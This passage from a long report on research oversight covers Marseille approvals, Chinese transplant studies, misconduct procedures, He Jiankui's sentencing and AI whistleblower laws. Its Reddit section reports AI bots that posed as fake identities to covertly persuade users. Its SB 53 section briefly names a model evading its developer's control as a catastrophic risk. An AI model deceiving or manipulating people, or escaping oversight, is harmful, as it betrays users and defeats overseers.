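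French courts opened a judicial investigation that September. Raoult was also banned from practising medicine for two years from 1 February 2025. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'Ordre des médecins alourdit la sanction contre Raoult* reports that the ban was mainly for promoting hydroxychloroquine without reliable evidence. The missing approvals have led to retractions of his papers.

### Transplant studies and the missing donors

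The people at risk in the Marseille papers were the participants, but in research on organ transplants from China, the gravest concern was about the people whose organs were used, who did not appear in the papers. For years, Chinese hospitals took many organs for transplant from executed prisoners, who can't give free consent.

The Australian bioethicist Wendy Rogers and colleagues (2019) searched three medical databases for papers published in English between January 2000 and April 2017 on recipients of heart, liver or lung transplants in mainland China. They found 445 studies covering 85,477 transplants. They recorded whether each study reported the source of the organs, the donors' consent and an ethics committee's approval. The team explains in *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China?*, published in The Medical Republic, that international professional standards bar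 publication of research that uses material from executed prisoners or lacks consent or approval.

In 412 of the studies (92.5 percent), the researchers did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and in 439 (99 percent), they did not report that the donors had consented. Yet in 73 percent, they claimed approval from an ethics committee, as ScienceAlert noted. Such a claim can be true but misleading, because the committee may have considered only the patients receiving the organs.

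Rogers and colleagues found 19 papers whose authors said they had used no prisoners' organs, but which included 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme. This is stronger evidence than a paper's failure to state where its organs came from, which doesn't prove that the donors were prisoners. Any editor who knew that China had no such programme before 2010 could have questioned the claim.

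Some journals had acted earlier. In 2012 the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* stopped considering papers on human organ transplants unless the authors could provide evidence of the donor's consent, though most editors evidently required less. Caplan, Rockman and Turka announced the policy and explicitly condemned the use of executed prisoners.

Journals retracted 15 Chinese transplant papers in 2019, which would be about 3 percent of the audit's list if all of them were on it. The notices show how little the authors could document when someone finally asked. According to a July notice, *Retraction* (2019), *PLOS ONE* withdrew a paper on cancers after liver transplants because its authors said that all the organs were voluntary but supplied neither an approval document nor consent forms. For a hepatitis study, the authors did send an approval, but another *Retraction* (2019) records that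 it was dated after recruitment had begun. Their first author argued that the team had studied only the recipients and had no part in obtaining organs, which may be true, but the study still depended on those organs.

Journals are still correcting the record. In 2026 a publisher retracted a liver cancer paper whose patients had received transplants between 2002 and 2007, on the grounds that every operation predated voluntary donation. The authors never replied to the publisher's questions, and the *Retraction* adds that several graphs contained duplicated data. Penalties for the authors beyond retraction are hard to find.

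### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Some studies attract so much criticism before publication that no journal has to decide whether to publish them. University of Zurich researchers tested whether AI-written arguments could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Over four months, they used AI bots to post 1,783 comments without telling the users, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The bots also tailored their arguments to each user's posting history. In their instructions to the AI models, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, iAfrica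 reports.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, which banned undisclosed AI. But the university told 404 Media that such assessments are not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), so the researchers could go ahead without following the advice. The forum's moderators also accused the team of switching to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. If they are right, this repeats the Marseille problem, in which researchers carried out a different study from the one their committee had approved.

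The experiment came to light because the researchers, after finishing it, contacted the moderators to debrief the community, as BGR recounts. The moderators complained to the university, asked it to block publication, and told their users in April 2025. In a draft of their findings, the researchers wrote that no user had ever said they suspected AI was writing the comments. Without the debrief, a journal's referees might have been the first outsiders to learn of the deception.

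Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. Its ethics committee promised stricter reviews and more coordination with online communities. It did not ask the team to withhold the results, which it considered important, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers decided not to publish after the public outcry, while Reddit was preparing legal demands.

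The moderators feared that publication would encourage more experiments of this kind, while the researchers thought people needed the findings to defend themselves against manipulation. Withholding the paper addressed neither concern well, because the main result had already circulated in the draft. The draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often users marked their view as changed. No referee has examined that figure, and the data that could test it remain private.

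### Work that avoids the check

An author whose paper is rejected can submit it to another journal. In 2015 the Chinese researcher Junjiu Huang reported the first use of CRISPR on human embryos. Top Western journals had rejected his paper, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018), but another journal published it. Huang's embryos could not have developed into babies, so his work was a much less serious matter than He Jiankui's experiment, but a researcher with worse intentions could also keep submitting to other journals.

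Preprint servers such as bioRxiv are quicker than journals. They usually screen submissions briefly, and bioRxiv's answer to Ferrell shows that a server can refuse unethical work. A preprint also lets critics see the work early. At the summit, He Jiankui said he had planned to post his manuscript, but colleagues had advised him to go through peer review first. If he had posted a plan or early results in 2017, outsiders could have objected before the pregnancy.

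Predatory journals charge authors a fee and publish almost anything, so their editors have no reason to ask awkward questions. A researcher loses some prestige by publishing in one, but patients and investors may not know that the journal is predatory. A respectable publisher's journal can also be a poor safeguard if its editors are too close to the authors. *New Microbes and New Infections*, an Elsevier journal with many members of the Marseille institute on its editorial board, published 135 of the 456 papers in the first audit.

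Companies can avoid journals. A clinic that sells an unproven treatment earns money from its customers, and a firm that tests persuasive messages on its own users can apply the results directly to a product. If a private company had run the Zurich experiment, it would have had no academic reason to debrief anyone. Journal checks therefore have the most influence over university researchers and companies that need published trials to convince doctors.

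### Automated screening

Frank and colleagues think publishers could automate much of the checking of approvals. They want authors to enter the approval number as searchable data, along with the country, the participants and the treatment. A program could then count how often each number appears and flag one that covers both pilgrims in Saudi Arabia and children in Niger. Such a program would probably have flagged number 09-022 within a few years of its first use.

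They don't estimate how often such a program would be wrong, and it could raise many false alarms. UK Biobank, a store of health data from half a million British volunteers, has a general ethics approval that thousands of papers on unrelated diseases properly cite. A program would need a regularly updated list of such exceptions.

Researchers have tested image screening more thoroughly. In 2023 the biologist Sholto David compared his own checks of hundreds of papers in the journal *Toxicology Reports* with those of a program called Imagetwin. David had found 63 papers with suspect duplications. The program found nearly all of these and another 41, so David had caught about six in ten of the total. Image screening doesn't show whether a duplication was an honest mistake or whether a study's participants gave consent.

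Detecting fabricated papers from their text is harder. Baptiste Scancar and colleagues trained a program to recognise the titles and abstracts of papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. It classified about 91 percent of the test papers correctly, then flagged roughly a tenth of 2.6 million cancer papers. If it wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones, editors would face nearly 100,000 false alarms, too many to investigate one by one.

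General-purpose AI models can also check whole papers for contradictions. The research critic Nick Brown checked 40 papers that YesNoError, a project that uses such models, had flagged by early 2025, and found 14 false alarms. Models have improved greatly since, so the false-alarm rate is probably lower now. A better model could flag an approval that predates the disease under study or, as Church did with He's manuscript, uncertainty about whether an experiment took place at the hospital that approved it.

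No program can tell from a manuscript alone whether a committee really met. To find out, someone at the journal has to contact the committee at an address the author didn't supply.

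## Investigations and sanctions after a report

When someone in an American laboratory reports faked data, the accused researcher's employer usually decides whether to investigate, gathers the evidence and reaches a verdict. The Office of Research Integrity then reviews the case. Few cases end in a federal finding of misconduct.

### The American process, step by step

The HHS regulation on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93, sets out the procedure. Its 2024 revision applies to allegations an institution receives on or after 1 January 2026. Earlier allegations remain under the 2005 version unless the institution and the accused both choose the new one.

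The integrity officer or another official starts with an assessment, a quick check of readily available information. If the allegation appears to fall under the regulation and is specific enough to follow up, the institution must open an inquiry. It must also collect the notebooks, data files and other records, if possible before telling the accused about the allegation. Deliberately destroying records after learning of the allegation is further evidence of misconduct.

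In the inquiry, the institution decides whether the allegation may have substance, but it can't find anyone guilty. It now has 90 days to finish the inquiry, up from 60. The accused can comment on the inquiry report, but the institution doesn't have to tell the complainant the outcome.

If the inquiry supports a full investigation, the institution must begin one within 30 days. The investigators interview the accused, the complainant and anyone else available who seems to have relevant information, and they transcribe each interview. The accused may read the transcripts but may not sit in on the witnesses' interviews. The accused then has 30 days to comment on a draft report. After that, a deciding official, who can't also be the integrity officer, rules on whether misconduct more likely than not occurred. The institution has 180 days to complete all of this unless the Office of Research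 Integrity grants an extension.

The office then reviews the institution's record and can ask for more evidence. It can close the case, settle it, or make its own finding and propose penalties. The researcher has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. Under the 2005 rules the judge held a hearing and weighed the evidence afresh, but under the new rules the judge only checks the written record for unreasonable conclusions and serious errors. That should make appeals quicker, though it gives researchers less chance to challenge the evidence.

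The revision also lets an institution add a second suspect to a case without a new inquiry, and it states that authorship disputes and reusing one's own text are not misconduct.

The regulation describes its penalties as remedial. HHS can seek a retraction, require supervision of the researcher's funded work, bar the researcher from advisory roles, end a grant or try to recover the money. Debarment, which cuts a researcher off from funding across the federal government, requires a separate procedure. A researcher loses a job or a medical licence only if the employer or licensing board acts too.

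The time limits for the inquiry and investigation, plus the 30 days between them, total 300 days, which is longer than a pregnancy. Under the regulation's emergency provision, an institution must tell the office immediately, at any stage, if people are in danger or the research should stop. But this applies only within a misconduct case, so it wouldn't cover an unapproved experiment with honestly reported data.

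### When an employer investigates its own staff

Employers are well placed to investigate because they hold the records and can order staff to cooperate. But a university that finds misconduct may have to repay grants, as Duke did, and may lose a scientist who brings in a lot of money. It may also be tempted to blame a junior lab member to protect a famous one.

The regulation deals mainly with individuals' conflicts of interest. Nobody handling a case should have an unresolved personal, professional or financial conflict with the people involved. But professors with no ties to the accused still work for an institution that might prefer a quiet outcome, and their committee only makes a recommendation to the deciding official. At the Karolinska Institute, the vice-chancellor rejected an outside investigator's finding of misconduct and cleared Macchiarini.

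Federal review is a partial safeguard that is weakest at the start of the process. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) opens a case when it receives a completed investigation report. A university that drops an allegation after the assessment only has to keep notes explaining why, in case ORI asks. A biased university can therefore protect someone most easily by dismissing the allegation early. ORI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 18 reviews of institutions' compliance that year, while the office kept records on more than 6,000 institutions.

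Sweden avoids part of the problem by having a national board decide misconduct cases. An American university could get some of the same benefit by giving outsiders a majority on its committee and publishing the reasons whenever the deciding official rejects the committee's advice.

### How many reports end in a finding

Between 1994 and 2003, the office opened about 34 cases and made 13 findings a year. Wells's projection of 2,325 suspected incidents a year assumes that scientists who didn't return the questionnaire had seen none. If they had seen as many as those who did, the figure would be 4,650. These estimates suggest that between 0.3 and 0.6 percent of suspected incidents ended in a federal finding.

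That figure may understate the share of guilty researchers who were caught, because some of the suspected incidents may have been honest mistakes. The survey relied on one colleague's account of each incident, and nobody heard from the accused. Among allegations to the office, 6 percent held up. If only the same share of the suspected incidents were real, the 13 findings would represent 5 to 9 percent of the real cases. A larger share may have been real, so the chance that a guilty researcher faced a federal finding was probably between 0.3 and 9 percent.

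Witnesses' reluctance to report explains only a small part of the gap. If all incidents had reached officials, instead of 58 percent, and the additional reports had been as strong as the others, the office would have made about 22 findings a year.

Most cases seem to have ended inside the institutions. The survey implies that officials heard of more than a thousand incidents a year. Yet only 248 institutions told the office about any allegation, inquiry or investigation between 1992 and 2001, and most of them reported a single incident. Perhaps many respondents counted telling a department head as a report, and the department head then settled the matter informally.

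The office now receives more allegations but makes fewer findings. The 2020 figures below come from the newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2021), and the 2024 figures come from the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025).

| Period | Allegations | Cases opened | Federal findings | Institution found misconduct, but office declined to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003, yearly average | about 220 (implied by the 6 percent) | 34 | 13 | not available |
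| Fiscal year 2020 | 204 | 34 | 11 | 26 |
| 2024 | 713 | 117 | 6 | 43 |
| 2025 | 446 | 147 | 2 | 82 |

The office declines to pursue a case when it thinks a separate federal finding is unwarranted or the institution's own penalties are enough. In 2025 it closed 127 cases that institutions had investigated, including 84 in which they had found misconduct. The two federal findings are therefore a poor measure of how much misconduct institutions confirmed.

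The number of findings also depends on the office's capacity. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* reports that the office announced only three findings in 2021, which a spokesperson blamed on pandemic closures and staffing problems, among other things.

When the office makes its own finding, it can publish a notice and inform the researcher's current employer. HHS proposed letting the office also publicise institutions' findings in cases where it made none itself, but dropped the idea after many commenters objected that this would breach confidentiality and exceed the office's role. A university that hires one of the 82 researchers may therefore never learn what the previous employer found.

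### Why harsher penalties do little when detection is rare

A researcher thinking about breaking a rule faces an expected penalty, which is the product of three quantities:

expected penalty = *d* × *f* × *s*

Here *d* is the chance that someone with the power to act learns of the violation, *f* is the chance that the case then ends in a finding, and *s* is the severity of the penalty.

If *d* × *f* is 1 percent and the penalty is a five-year ban on funding, the expected penalty is about 18 days without funding. Doubling the ban to ten years adds only another 18 days, which would do little to deter someone who hopes a faked result will win them a professorship. Raising *d* × *f* to 10 percent would increase the expected penalty to about six months, even with a five-year ban.

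In the formula, doubling the severity has the same effect as doubling the chance of a finding. But there is far more room to raise a chance of 1 percent than to worsen a penalty that already ends a career. Harsher penalties may also make a finding less likely, because a colleague may hesitate to report a friend who could go to prison, and a committee may demand stronger proof before ruining someone. If doubling the penalty halved the chance of a finding, it would add no deterrence.

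The formula leaves out the harm an accusation does even when investigators clear the researcher. It also uses the real odds, while people act on what they think the odds are.

He Jiankui seems to have misjudged the penalty more than the chance of detection. He planned to announce the births himself, so he wasn't relying on permanent secrecy, and he may well have expected praise. Chen and colleagues report that the website of the *People's Daily*, an official Chinese newspaper, first celebrated the twins as "a historical breakthrough" and then deleted the item as criticism spread. A clear, binding law against implanting edited embryos might have deterred him, but a longer prison sentence wouldn't have, because he didn't expect to be sentenced.

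### The sentences in the He case

He Jiankui's university fired him. On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial*, 2019), he and two collaborators pleaded guilty, and the court said they had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain".

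The collaborators worked at medical institutions in the same province. Zhang Renli received two years in prison and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou received a suspended 18-month sentence and a fine of 500,000 yuan, as KTVU's *China convicts 3 researchers involved in gene-edited babies* reports. The doctors did not know that the embryos they transferred had been edited, according to the Xinhua account quoted by Sixth Tone.

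Prosecutors relied on the crime of practising medicine without a qualification because the guidelines against implanting edited embryos weren't binding. A qualified doctor who did the same thing might have been harder to convict. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime that carries up to seven years in prison, according to the Genetic Literacy Project (2024).

The fine may have been a minor part of the punishment. Chen and colleagues put He's personal wealth at several billion yuan, presumably mostly in company shares. If that is roughly right, the fine was about a thousandth of his wealth.

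Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* reports that the health ministry also banned the three men from ever working with human reproductive technology, and the science ministry banned them from applying for research funding. But Chinese ministries can't enforce these bans abroad. Martschenko and Rasheed point out in The Hastings Center's *Transcending Borders in the Ethical Oversight of Human Genome Editing* that China's blacklist has no official status in other countries, and they question how well China itself would enforce it.

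### Returning to research

Many American penalties are meant for researchers who will keep working. In 2024, for example, the Office of Research Integrity's penalties included supervision plans, which make sense only for people who may still do federally funded research. He Jiankui received a much harsher punishment and also returned to research.

He left prison in 2022 and opened a laboratory in Beijing that autumn to develop affordable gene therapies for rare diseases (Fortune, 2023). The first was for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The ban on reproductive technology did not cover this work because it was somatic.

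The funding ban didn't stop him either, because he turned to private donors. He told MIT Technology Review that Chinese and American companies were paying for his work, but he wouldn't name them. He also said he had refused offers of money to continue his earlier work in countries with lax rules. If so, his own choice did more than the Chinese ban to keep him from editing embryos for pregnancies abroad. At the time he said he would experiment only on mice, monkeys and human embryos that couldn't develop.

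Foreign officials may not know about a conviction. After He Jiankui's visa embarrassed Hong Kong in 2023, the city announced that it would start asking visa applicants for their criminal records (Fortune, 2023).

He Jiankui's scientific standing is harder to judge. WIRED's *BABY MAKER* says he had published no results from the Duchenne project, although he claimed a pharmaceutical company had taken it on. He had also begun talking about editing embryos again, this time to prevent Alzheimer's disease. The Star's *Genes, power and controversy* (2026) reports that by January 2026 he saw more opportunity for researchers who push boundaries. His case is a poor guide to what happens to most sanctioned researchers, who lack his fame and can't attract donors as easily.

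### A faster response in Shanghai

The child's death in the Shanghai gene-editing trial stayed out of public view for about 16 months. After the press reported it, the Chinese authorities took less than four months to punish the researchers. Most of the delay came from a low *d*, the term in the formula for the chance that someone with power to act finds out.

The city's investigators found that the researchers had failed to flag warning signs from a safety study in monkeys and had left the death out of a paper. The hospital's ethics committee had approved the treatment without enough safety evidence, and the consent form did not highlight the risk of death. The Straits Times reports that the two researchers whom the authorities fired are also barred from government science projects for five years.

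The investigators found no fabricated data. An American misconduct inquiry might have considered whether leaving out the death amounted to falsification, but it would not have covered the approval or the consent form.

Qiu (2026) reports in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that the family had paid the team $860,000 to develop the treatment. A ban on government projects may have little effect on a researcher whose patients can pay that much. Qiu also reports that the head of a rare-disease organisation knew of other trials with unreported deaths but would speak only anonymously because she feared political repercussions. Harsh penalties for the Shanghai team won't reveal those deaths unless people like her can report them safely.

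### Inquiries at Rice and Stanford

American universities handled He's associates much more quietly. Rice University said in November 2018 that it had not known about the work and had begun "a full investigation" of Michael Deem, according to CNN's *Rice professor under investigation for role in 'world's first gene-edited babies'* (2018). BioSpace's *The Other Shoe Dropped* reported that the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, one of Deem's funders, was also investigating. It wasn't known whether any federal money had funded the project.

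Rice had given no public update on its investigation by January 2020, when its student newspaper, The Rice Thresher, covered He's conviction in *Rice Ph.D graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced to three years* (2020). Williams notes that Deem left the university that summer. The outcome of the investigation doesn't appear to have become public, so outsiders can't tell whether Rice cleared him, disciplined him or dropped the matter when he left. That is unfair to Deem if he did nothing wrong, and it prevents other universities from learning from any misconduct.

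Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and William Hurlbut within months. Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement* reports that a faculty member and an outside investigator carried out the review.

Stanford released a statement but not the review, and the statement left out how the reviewers weighed Quake's congratulations on the pregnancy. Clearing the three of participation also doesn't settle whether they should have warned somebody. The names were already public, so Stanford could have published the reasoning with private details removed.

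### Whether to punish people who stayed silent

The American misconduct rules don't punish witnesses for staying silent. An investigation report that recommends a finding must name the person who committed the fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and a colleague who only heard about it hasn't committed any of them.

In a Hastings Center essay, Martschenko and Rasheed suggest that top journals could refuse papers from both offenders and "knowing enablers" of unethical genetic research. Journals can do this across borders, and many scientists would fear being refused more than a letter from a foreign ministry. The essay doesn't define an enabler. Recruiting participants or finding investors clearly helps an offender, but it is less clear that merely listening does.

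Supporters of punishing silence can argue that a witness who does nothing leaves other people to bear all the consequences. A penalty would give the witness a personal reason to speak. It would also be hardest on the people who know the most, whose warnings are the most useful.

But such a penalty would have the same weakness as other rare penalties, because a failure to report is normally discovered only after the experiment is. It could also lead people to avoid learning about forbidden experiments. Mello asked He Jiankui not to keep him informed, and a threat of punishment would make such requests more common. Researchers with forbidden plans might confide in fewer people, leaving fewer who could report them. A witness who had already hesitated for a month would have a new reason never to report.

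Another objection is fairness. Porteus and others said they hadn't known how to alert the authorities. Greely didn't think the three cleared scientists had done anything wrong, but he wished that each had done more and that science had a framework encouraging them to. Chen and colleagues worry that blaming individuals distracts from the wider conditions behind the experiment. They agree with another scholar that blaming He alone overlooks the responsibilities of his university and the authorities.

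A narrow rule could meet most of these objections. Universities could require their staff to tell a named official about any serious plan for a forbidden experiment on people, including one abroad. They could penalize only staff who had firm evidence that the experiment was going ahead, and spare anyone who reported late but before investigators contacted them. Under this rule, Quake and Mello would have had to report the April 2018 news of the pregnancy. Porteus would have had to report the plan he heard about, but he wouldn't have been penalized for not doing so, because he believed he had stopped it. Since no such rule existed in 2018, it would be wrong to punish any of them under it now.

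## Reporting unsafe AI research from inside companies

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, so they may not protect an engineer who warns that an AI company is about to release a dangerous model. The engineer often has no violation to report, because no ethics committee has to approve the work and the release may break no law. By contrast, someone who reports an unapproved experiment on people can point to the missing approval.

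*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research group LawAI, gives an example of a gap in whistleblower protection. Suppose safety tests find that users can easily trick a model into giving expert help with a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of a violation of any law or regulation, so it would not protect an employee who told the government about the tests unless the release was illegal.

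Trade secret law makes this worse. Since 2016, a federal law has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who hands over test results showing a danger that breaks no law can't count on that immunity. Some limits are still reasonable. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could get a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees, and publishing the details of a dangerous capability might help someone copy it. Both risks are much smaller when the report goes confidentially to a government office.

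### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to disparage it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. The terms banned even criticism based on public facts. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing that people who signed couldn't tell anyone they had, according to the San Francisco Public Press. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms.

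In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed a public letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

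Some OpenAI staff also had lawyers write to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission's job is to protect investors, not to oversee AI safety, but it has a rule against agreements that stop people from reporting securities violations to it. The United States had no AI regulator with a similar rule.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written partly to fill this gap. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts extra duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two frontier developers with confidence, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large.

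Any employee of these companies can report a violation of SB 53 itself, because California's general law already protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53, officially the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. So if a company promises in its framework to run a certain safety test before releasing a model and skips it, an employee can report a violation even though no law required that test. But each company writes its own framework, so employees have little to report if the company commits to very little in it.

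SB 53 gives a smaller group, "covered employees", the right to report a danger that breaks no law. *Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that courts could read this broadly or narrowly. A broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) if the theft causes a loss of property. The term might include only part of the safety team if read narrowly. An employee has to guess which reading a court will adopt before deciding whether to report.

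The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, resulting from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways:

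- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Some very dangerous models fall outside this list. LawAI's earlier guide, on a draft of SB 53, gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective instructions for building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The final law does not cover that case either. It also does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large the damage.

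The law doesn't specify how likely the disaster must be, either. If an engineer thinks a model has a 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, the expected toll is 100, twice the threshold. But a court might not accept that a 1 percent chance is "foreseeable and material".

### Where the report goes

Under California's AI law, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't protect reports to the press, even when people are in imminent danger. LawAI doubts that a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, as does Luskin (2025) in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Luskin adds that the text is unclear about whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. FindLaw has the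 full text of this section of the law.

Employees can also use the state Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review of a call, but the protection after that stage is less clear. LawAI's criticism that the law requires no confidentiality in reports to the state is therefore only partly right.

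Large developers must also run an internal reporting channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. These duties give the employee more feedback than American misconduct rules give a complainant, who may never learn how an inquiry ended.

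SB 53's anonymous reporting channel may not keep employees anonymous. If six people knew about a failed safety test, the company can probably work out who reported it, and LawAI notes that nothing in the law explicitly forbids it to try. Employees can use the channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, which is a stricter test. If someone with an honest but poorly founded worry used the channel properly and was identified, SB 53 might not protect them.

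The burden of proof in a retaliation case falls mostly on the company, as it does under the law for staff of federal grantees. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether denying such an order would discourage other employees from reporting. It can also award legal costs.

Specialists disagree about compensation for whistleblowers. Luskin and Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, criticizes the new section for not expressly providing it. LawAI thinks whistleblowers can still win damages because SB 53 leaves the remedies in other California laws in place. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, but a business with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under 11 minutes. The only serious deterrent is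 therefore a lawsuit, which the employee has to bring.

### The argument over who should be covered

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments in early September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed the law, removed the protections for contractors. The San Francisco Public Press, which traced the changes, reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Contractors also do much of the safety testing.

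The senator behind the law, Scott Wiener, called it balanced and "light touch". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the law, defended its narrower coverage. Gandhi said that if too many people had these protections, more people would use them unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took companies' fears for their trade secrets seriously. LawAI also sees an advantage in the narrower coverage, because safety staff are likely to make better-informed reports.

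The trade secret argument against protecting more people isn't very convincing. SB 53 protects only reports to the government or to certain people inside the company, and the state's public records law exempts the reports that officials receive. A contractor who calls the Attorney General therefore doesn't make any secrets public. Concern about secrets is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, which SB 53 already does. Protecting more people would probably lead to more mistaken reports, but the burden would fall mainly on the officials who read them.

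Critics have sometimes overstated the law's faults too. Its text explicitly covers foreseeable risks, although the San Francisco Public Press reports that it doesn't protect warnings made before harm occurs. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the risk, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy makes the objection more persuasively, saying "Someone has to have a crystal ball". An engineer may know that a model is dangerous but have no good way of estimating whether it could injure 40 people or 60.

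Other laws set no numerical threshold. New York protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and Illinois has a similar rule for all employees. The federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and they cover reports of safety hazards that break no law. These protections have not obviously flooded those industries with frivolous reports, though their hazards are better understood than those of AI.

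Outside evaluators, who test models for companies without being employed by them, may be the most important group that SB 53 leaves unprotected. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that lawmakers cut protections for evaluators at the last minute, and that a non-disclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator or even to the company's own board. This group is about to grow, as a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Those auditors will have inside knowledge, as employees do, but won't have the protection SB 53 gives employees.

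### Europe's reporting tool

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the safety duties into law by requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. Failing to do so is a breach, so a person who reports it doesn't need a special provision covering reports of dangers that break no law.

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, opened an online reporting tool. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and the office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The tool is similar to the channel that WHO's committee proposed for genome editing, but it has actually been built, and the office that runs it has powers over the companies.

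Protection from retaliation came later. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. For the tool's first eight months, someone who used it could rely on the directive only if the problem also broke another EU law the directive covers, such as those on product safety or privacy. Now a contractor or former employee who reports a breach of the AI Act should have the same protection as one who reports an unsafe medicine. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, wants California to copy the directive's deadlines for acknowledging and answering reports.

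Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might take their concerns to Europe if they can't find an expert at home. They could do this because the large American companies sell their models there. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries and would probably do little to protect someone in San Francisco whose American employer fires them.

### The proposed federal law

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to create one, with five co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House (Office of Chuck Grassley, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection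 Act*).

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal the technology, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. They could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress, and a company couldn't use a non-disclosure agreement or compulsory arbitration to stop them. Those who proved retaliation could get their job back, double their lost pay, and receive damages.

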